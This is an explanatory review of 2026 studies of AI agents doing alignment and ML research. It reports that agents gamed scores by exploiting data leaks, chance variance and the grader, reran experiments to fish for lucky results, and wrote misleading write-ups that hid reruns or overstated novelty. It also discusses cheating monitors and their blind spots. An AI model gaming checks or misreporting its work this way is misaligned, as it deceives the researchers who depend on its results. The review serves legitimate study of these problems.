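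Anthropic also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped, which is plausible but untested. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried on the production system.

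The agents also raised their scores without improving supervision. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers without the teacher. Others exploited chance differences between training runs, or used the scoring system to learn about the hidden answers. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The human researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

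Even without trickery, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever did well on the test questions. The usual remedy is to test on data from a different source, but on mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the original data also did well on the new data, which had the same patterns. The 0.94 on mathematics is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish how good the method is.

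### Ten alignment failures, 48 hours each

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), addressed faults in current AI systems, whereas the first had used an analogy for future ones. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. A team of five agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours, or until it stopped making progress. For each attempt, the agents had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

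The researchers designed the study to be harder to game. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, never saw the test questions, and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and another copy of Claude checked the code against the description and the rules.

The score resembles PGR. On each benchmark, it is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 90% of one gap and 40% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, while closing 90% of one and none of the other gives 0.

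The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
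| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

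For each failure, the researchers withheld another benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The benchmarks use fixed questions, so the researchers also used Petri, an open-ended auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length, but the size of the gain varied. For prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

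Most of the benefit also came from the early gains in score. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking for each of these two failures. The middle-ranked deception method did about as well in the audit as the winner, and the middle-ranked prompt injection method had 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. With four methods per failure, this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the last gains in score came mostly from fitting the benchmarks.

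After training, all ten models scored lower on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check for lost capability because the test had too few questions to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* stated in its first version that the methods preserved general capability. The later version changed this to "largely preserving" and dropped "Reliably" from the title.

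### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. For three failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

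But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while each team of agents tried about 150 methods and reported the best. Few researchers would expect their first version to work. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could search for promising methods for people to refine.

A separate test gives better evidence about the value of human ideas. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and let all the agents experiment freely. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that ideas from experienced researchers added little on these problems, though all the agents had read a survey of methods people had published.

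### From small models to a bigger one

The April methods had failed to help a production model, so the researchers ran a different test in August. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best training set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

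This is the strongest sign in either study that the approach might be useful in practice. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test. Anthropic's full training must also address many problems besides these ten, and nobody checked whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Cheating was less of a problem than in April. After the main runs, a monitor using Opus 4.8 flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). About two thirds of these only resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But the agents were also Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify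 as cheating. Agents can also mislead people without manipulating the score, as they did in their reports in InnovationEval, a comparison with human researchers.

### A contest with a stricter referee

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger contest that the company ran in August 2026. Agents had to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to predict text at a fixed level of accuracy, using as few training steps as possible. They could change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters at each step) and related settings. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which the public leaderboard had not yet accepted, needed 2,600.

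Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models. Each run had eight powerful GPUs and no internet access, and the longest took more than eight days. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which closed (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7% of the gap. This score has the same form as PGR. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 steps (53.6%), Kimi K3 2,930 (52.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,042 (35.9%).

The rules made it hard to win by luck. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from random starting points it couldn't change, and their average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect introduced these rules because agents in earlier runs had abused the statistical test. This time, a monitor that ran hourly found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

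Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, which resembled published ones, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models got further with these ideas because they ran better experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. One late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

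Small differences in the ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising of several runs for each model. The 10-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 steps is probably real.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had already beaten the human record, reaching 2,930 steps when the best human result was 2,990. By August people had lowered the record to 2,600, and no agent in the new contest matched it. The August agents had no internet access, so we can't tell from the two contests whether people or agents were improving faster.

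### Are evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues argue that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Finding a score worth raising is the hard part if agents can raise almost any score for a few dollars an hour.

The best evidence for this is an experiment in the August study, in which Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second one and −11.9% on a third. Three more teams, each given a different jailbreak benchmark, all raised their scores on it, but their average improvement on other benchmarks was close to zero. The agents were equally capable in each case, so the choice of benchmarks determined whether their methods were useful.

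A second example concerns refusals. The easiest way for a model to seem safe is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. When agents worked on all ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0 but broke the researchers' limit on unnecessary refusals. The best attempt within the limit got 21.6. Without the limit, the researchers would have reported a score more than twice as high for a less helpful model.

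The speedrun counts against the other half of the argument, that ideas have become easy to produce. It had a good score and strict rules, but the agents found only familiar ideas and fell short of the human record. In the August alignment study, too, 98% of the attempts on sycophancy used one published technique. Agents seem very good at finding, combining and tuning known methods, which is enough where researchers haven't tried the obvious combinations. It may not be enough for problems that need a new idea, even if the score measures progress perfectly.

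People did much more in the April study than choose research directions, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls "the only meaningful role a human played." They also chose the problem, built the datasets, removed patterns that gave away answers, and caught the cheating. For the August paper, people read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. The first version of that paper stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers more carefully to evaluations specified in advance, though people chose those evaluations too.

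### Research that has no score

One objection to both studies is that the researchers chose problems because they could score them. Anthropic agrees, calling weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation" and saying that most alignment problems are much less neat. In Carlsmith's grouping, the problems in both studies are "number-go-up" tasks, the easiest kind to evaluate. Success on them is weak evidence that AI can do other alignment work, such as deciding whether a set of experiments is enough to call a model safe.

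Anthropic replies that solving this problem could help with the others. If people can judge research plans only imperfectly, a good weak-to-strong method could use their judgements to train a model that judges plans better than they do. That model could then score research agents' work on problems that have no natural score.

It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because PGR requires a strong model trained on true labels, and research plans have none. In April, one method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, and the researchers found out only because they had the answers for code.

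Human teachers may also differ from a weak model. Burns and colleagues note that a future model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human errors easier for it to reproduce than to correct. Today's strong models have also been trained on many human answers to questions like those in the tests, so they may already be able to produce the right answer when the weak teacher can't. The right answer may be harder to get from a model when the question is beyond human knowledge.

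The label-correcting method has a related weakness. It replaces the teacher's label with the strong model's when the two differ and the teacher seems unreliable. This helped when the strong model was usually right. But if a future model had a consistent bias, such as labelling models like itself as safe, the method could replace correct human judgements with the model's mistakes. Without true labels, nobody could measure the resulting drop in the score.

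Some of this is testable. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't, or research finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could train a judge on the non-experts' labels and calculate a PGR from the experts' answers or the finished results. A method that did well across many such tests would deserve more trust than one that only raised a score on chat replies.

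## InnovationEval and TasteVal, which compare agents with human researchers

A score can show that one training method beats another, but not whether a good researcher would have done better. In October 2026, two organisations published tests comparing AI systems with human researchers on AI research problems, and the results seem at first to contradict each other. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents had to invent a training method. The best agent that didn't already know the human solution achieved 15% of that solution's improvement. In TasteVal, from P-Zero Research, the best model used its computing time more than twice as efficiently as human experts did.

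### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which the task was to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Post-training improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

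Epoch AI then compared their results with those of a human-written paper that neither model had seen. This is a withheld-answer test, but it is more open than First Proof or TheoPhysEval because any new technique that improved the model as much as the human method did would have counted.

### How the human method works

The paper is *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), which uses a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). SDPO addresses two weaknesses of the usual reinforcement learning approach, which compares each attempt at a question with the average attempt. First, every word in a failed attempt is penalized equally, including the words that were fine. Second, if every attempt fails, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing.

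Often there is more information available than pass or fail. When a program crashes, for example, the error message usually names the line. SDPO uses such feedback as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The training program collects feedback, such as an error message, or a correct answer if another attempt at the same question succeeded.
3. The program adds the feedback to the prompt and goes back through the original answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each token, it calculates how likely the same model would be to write it, now that the prompt includes the feedback. The model doesn't write a new answer.
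4. Where the feedback makes a token less likely, the program trains the model to write that token less often even without feedback. Where the feedback makes a token more likely, it does the opposite.

The model is therefore its own teacher. ("Distillation" means training one model to reproduce another's probabilities.) The size of the push on each token is

log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

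Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a small model that had to write a Python function returning all numbers from 1 to *n*. It wrote "range(1, n + 1)", which is correct in Python, but the feedback was "Don't include n." If the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 90% before the feedback and 10% after it, the push is ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, so "+ 1" becomes less likely. The word "return" is about as likely before and after, so its push is close to ln 1 = 0. The usual recipe would have pushed down every part of the answer equally.

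On competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of the usual method. SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers to reach 41.2%. It also helped when the only feedback was right or wrong, because a correct attempt could serve as feedback for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% without it.

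### From 35% to 15%

Sol's method improved on the existing technique, while Fable 5's did not. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. If SDPO's gain were the 7.6 percentage points from the programming problems, 35% would be 2.7 points and 15% would be 1.1. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

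Both agents reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, so reporting only that run will make the method look like an improvement.

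The agents' written reasoning shows that both recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model made during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

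In their write-ups, the agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They explained in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that the ideas came from it. According to Owen and Bye, nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, but they would have misled a reader. The referees in First Proof had similar complaints about citations. However, a referee can judge a mathematical proof without trusting the author, while a reader of an experimental paper has to trust the author's account of how many runs there were or go through the logs. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using agents.

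### Knowing the answer was not enough

While Epoch AI was preparing its report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Testing them could therefore still measure whether they could carry out the method, but not whether they would have invented it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never acknowledged building on an existing method, although it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original researchers.

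Owen and Bye take this as evidence that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. One possible explanation is that SDPO depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Hübotter and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the teacher was a slowly changing average of recent versions of the model instead of the current version. An agent that leaves out such a detail might conclude from a few poor runs that the idea doesn't work, as Fable 5.1 may have done.

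### Research taste as saved computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its test doesn't measure how well participants pick problems, because they are all given the same ones. It also tries to exclude programming skill by having the model under test, the Researcher, describe experiments only in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempt can use one powerful GPU for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period.

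Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. It provides about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens for training a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. The web text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so equal shares would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to find out whether that much repetition helps, which pages to discard and what order to put the rest in, and each trial uses GPU time.

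Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets as the models, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

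The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the human baseline needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed to reach it. Because two attempts rarely finish with equal scores, Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker one. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5. The compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If instead the model took 40 hours to reach a lower final score than the expert's, and the expert had reached that score after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10 / 40 = 0.25.

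### Twice as efficient, with a wide margin of error

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 had about 1.7, but its interval extended well below 1, so it may be no better than the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving it out of the whole comparison hardly changed their results.

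The 2.3 also relies partly on an indirect comparison with people. Once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison doesn't measure how much further it gets. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure recent models' efficiency relative to Claude Opus 5.0, then multiply it by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. If a model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the model would get 1.8. Errors in either number carry over to the result.

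Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months). But the models' final scores relative to the experts, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

These rates can differ so much because later improvements take longer to find. If an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40, a model that finishes on 0.8 has a compute multiplier of 10 / 40 = 0.25, and one that finishes on 0.9 has 20 / 40 = 0.5. The multiplier doubles, although the final score is only an eighth higher. So "doubling every three months" describes how much GPU time a model's choices save, and doesn't mean its results become twice as good.

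Attempts by Opus 5.5 also cost much less, averaging $282 including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, which was mostly pay. With equal spending, the model would probably do better. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

### How both results can be true

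TasteVal and InnovationEval measured different kinds of work. A TasteVal task comes with a clear problem, and scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes, so the Researcher quickly learns whether an idea helped. In InnovationEval the agents also had measurements to improve, but they had to invent and build a new technique themselves, and they had 75 times as much GPU time to manage.

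The evidence doesn't support attributing the difference to programming, even though TasteVal's Coder does all the programming. When Opus 4.8 did both the directing and the coding on the TasteVal tasks, its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only directed the Coder, a gap well within the margin of error. Writing correct code for a small experiment is apparently no longer the hard part, though getting a delicate method such as SDPO to work may still be hard.

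A better explanation is that TasteVal does not require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected ones.

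But none of the human submissions was invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Experienced researchers with 40 GPU-hours and a clear score also did well by combining known techniques, so neither people nor agents have much reason to invent in TasteVal. It therefore can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing.

Having a quick, reliable score also matters. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the comparison disadvantaged the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, most research is more like the hidden-score versions, since researchers usually have to decide how to measure progress.

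Models and people also differed in how they handled chance. The strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol exploited this variation by repeating runs to benefit from it rather than to measure it. TasteVal makes this harder by hiding the final test score. An AI auditor found no reward hacking in the newest models' final submissions, and people confirmed its findings.

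### Which humans to compare with

The choice of human baseline may explain as much of the difference as the tasks do. Eleven researchers developed SDPO, and Epoch AI could choose it because it had already succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method fail and never become a paper. A typical research team given 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Sol's 15% therefore measures an ordinary attempt by an agent against an unusually successful one by people.

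TasteVal's baseline is less strongly selected, because with 24 experts and eight tasks it is the best of about three attempts per task. The experts worked under the same conditions as the models, which is fairer than the comparison in Anthropic's August study, where people couldn't test their ideas. But researchers don't normally describe every experiment to a coding agent and then wait for a report, and most would now use AI to help interpret results. The benchmark therefore shows only how Opus 5.5 compares with experts working in this way.

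InnovationEval also has only one target paper so far, and Owen and Bye present the results as early. SDPO may suit current agents unusually well or badly, and nobody will know until Epoch AI repeats the exercise with other papers, as it plans to. It will have to keep finding new papers anyway, because each one stops being a useful test once models have trained on it. TasteVal's secret tasks should last longer, but outsiders can't inspect them. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that these tasks are small and easy to check compared with research at leading companies.

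People use such numbers in forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might speed itself up, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it also holds for research at a much larger scale, and that models' ability to choose problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves as quickly as their ability to choose experiments.

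### A wider check on invention

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests invention on 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning, from robotics to weather forecasting. In each task, an agent has to improve one component of a system, such as the training objective. The agent gets the full code of at least three strong human methods, but it can't change the scoring program or the shared training settings, or raise its score by making the model bigger. It also has to do well in at least three settings, which rules out tricks that work on only one dataset.

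On each measurement, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. The best human methods averaged 42.6, below 50 because the strongest method often differs between measurements. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0. Its first attempts averaged 28.1, so testing and revising closed more than half of the gap to the best human methods. It beat the human average in two areas, robotics and optimisation.

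These agents could run only three tests per task before submitting, and their results were compared with the best published methods. Most researchers would probably also lose to those methods under the same limits. The models tested are also old. Sina's *Auto-Research「终极大考」* (August 2026) reports that newer models have raised the top scores but still have plenty of room for improvement.

The agents' submissions are more informative than the gap in scores. Experts who examined them found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why these should help. Prime Intellect's training contest in August, with newer models and far more time, also produced no fundamentally new method. Counting InnovationEval and TasteVal, there are now four tests in which agents found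 few or no new ideas, although only two of the four required one.

More freedom did not help in MLS-Bench either. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide up the computing time for two of the three full-size tests as they liked, for example by trying ideas on smaller models first. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of that time. Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and got worse results. This finding may be out of date, because TasteVal measures the same skill of deciding how to use computing time, and Opus 5.5 now beats experts on it. The lack of new ideas, however, has lasted through several generations of models.

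Like Anthropic's studies, all these tests need a numerical score to compare, which limits them to narrow tasks, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. Shadow evaluations avoid this limit by having researchers judge a whole paper.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how their own researchers use agents every day, which benchmarks don't capture. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

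According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours that people work. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

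These figures measure how much agents do, not how much of it is useful, so the pointless reruns in InnovationEval would count as work. OpenAI also reports that each researcher who runs experiments now runs more of them than ever, but more computing power became available over the same period, as well as more agents.

OpenAI's data on the type of work shows that agents did more at every stage of research between January and August, but rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. InnovationEval allowed no such help, so its agents had nobody to tell them that an idea was old or that a result was noise. An agent that would fail alone could still be very useful to a researcher who notices such problems.

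OpenAI's longer-term aim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that can then do the same. According to Fortune (2026), the company acknowledged in the same report that it does not yet know how to reach this goal safely. For now, its researchers choose what to work on and decide whether the results are good enough to use.

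## Shadow evaluations and peer review, where experts judge the paper

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few researchers in the field, who score it and recommend whether to accept it. Developers have used peer review to test AI research systems because reviewers can judge any kind of research, including work with no numerical measure of success. If reviewers accept a paper without knowing that an AI system wrote it, the system can presumably do research at the level that journal or conference expects.

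### One paper out of three

In March 2026 the journal Nature published the best-known attempt. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It works in four phases:

1. It collects research ideas and drops any that are too close to published work.
2. It writes code and runs experiments, trying many variants and building on the best one at each stage.
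3. It writes the paper from its notes and plots, searching the literature for citations over 20 rounds.
4. An automated reviewer, which is also a language model, grades the result.

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

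Workshops are much easier to get into than the conferences that host them. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At that rate, about two of every three ordinary submissions would be accepted on average, while one of the AI Scientist's three was accepted. The researchers also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit them. They judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

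Lu and colleagues reported all three submissions and did not submit papers anywhere else. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that other developers could submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

### When two committees read the same papers

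Even for papers written by humans, acceptance depends a lot on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

These two figures are consistent. Suppose one committee accepts 50 of 200 papers, and a second committee rejects 25 of those 50 and accepts 25 of the other 150. The committees then disagree on 50 of the 200 papers, or a quarter. The second committee accepts 50% of the papers the first accepted and 17% of those the first rejected.

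Submissions have grown so fast that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviewers aren't experts on the papers they receive. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to check every line. A reviewer with only a few hours may not find out whether an AI system's result is correct, new and useful. Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-written submissions to make these problems worse.

### Handing over an unpublished question

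Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026, revised in August) wanted graders who knew the subject much better. In their shadow evaluations, an AI agent gets the main question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors, who have spent months on that question, then grade the agent's attempt as if it were a NeurIPS submission.

They ran two shadow evaluations. The question for the Personas paper, from the UK AI Security Institute and others, was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that people can control separately. For example, a developer can train a model to be more formal, then subtract the old values of its parameters from the new ones. The difference gives a direction for changing the parameters to make the model more formal. The agent had to find out whether such directions are independent, whether they can be combined, and whether they affect behaviour that nobody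 trained.

The TabPFN paper, from the University of Toronto and others, was about models that make predictions from tables. A hospital could give such a model a table of past patients with known outcomes and ask it to predict outcomes for new patients. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictions may get worse without anybody noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes, without access to the new patients' outcomes. The alarm also had to use a distinctive feature of these models' internal workings.

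Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for GPUs, full internet access, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could delegate work to subagents (other copies of the model) and ask several AI reviewers for feedback. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach.

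They rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

### Six ideas in fourteen hours

The TabPFN agent started well. It came up with six approaches that used signals inside the model, such as how it distributes its attention over the labelled examples. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, had tried similar ideas.

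Within fourteen hours the agent had tested and rejected all six. It had mostly used data it had artificially altered, and its experiments were too small to justify giving up. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that these internal signals don't help, and it didn't change course again.

Much of the remaining work was competent. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "weak reject".

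The agent stopped with 3.5 hours left. The researchers gave it another day and asked for a more readable version because the original was nearly incomprehensible. It submitted the final draft two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer had given yet another "weak reject", and 59% of its model budget, or about $1,770, was unspent.

The first of the finished paper's three main claims was that no alarm can detect a change in how patients' data relate to their outcomes if the data themselves look the same as before. This is true but obvious, because an alarm that monitors only the data has no change to detect. The second was that the model's internal signals give no advantage in detecting other changes. Nguyen said that concluding this from a few failed signals was "a huge leap" and "highly non-scientific".

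The third claim was that a simple test based on the model's confidence beats two published methods. On artificial changes, the test scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but on real ones it scored only 0.60. Nguyen also noticed that the test was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another, and that the paper described it differently in two places. The agent had written its own version of one of the published methods even though the original code was public, so the test may have beaten only a poor version of that method.

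### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures.

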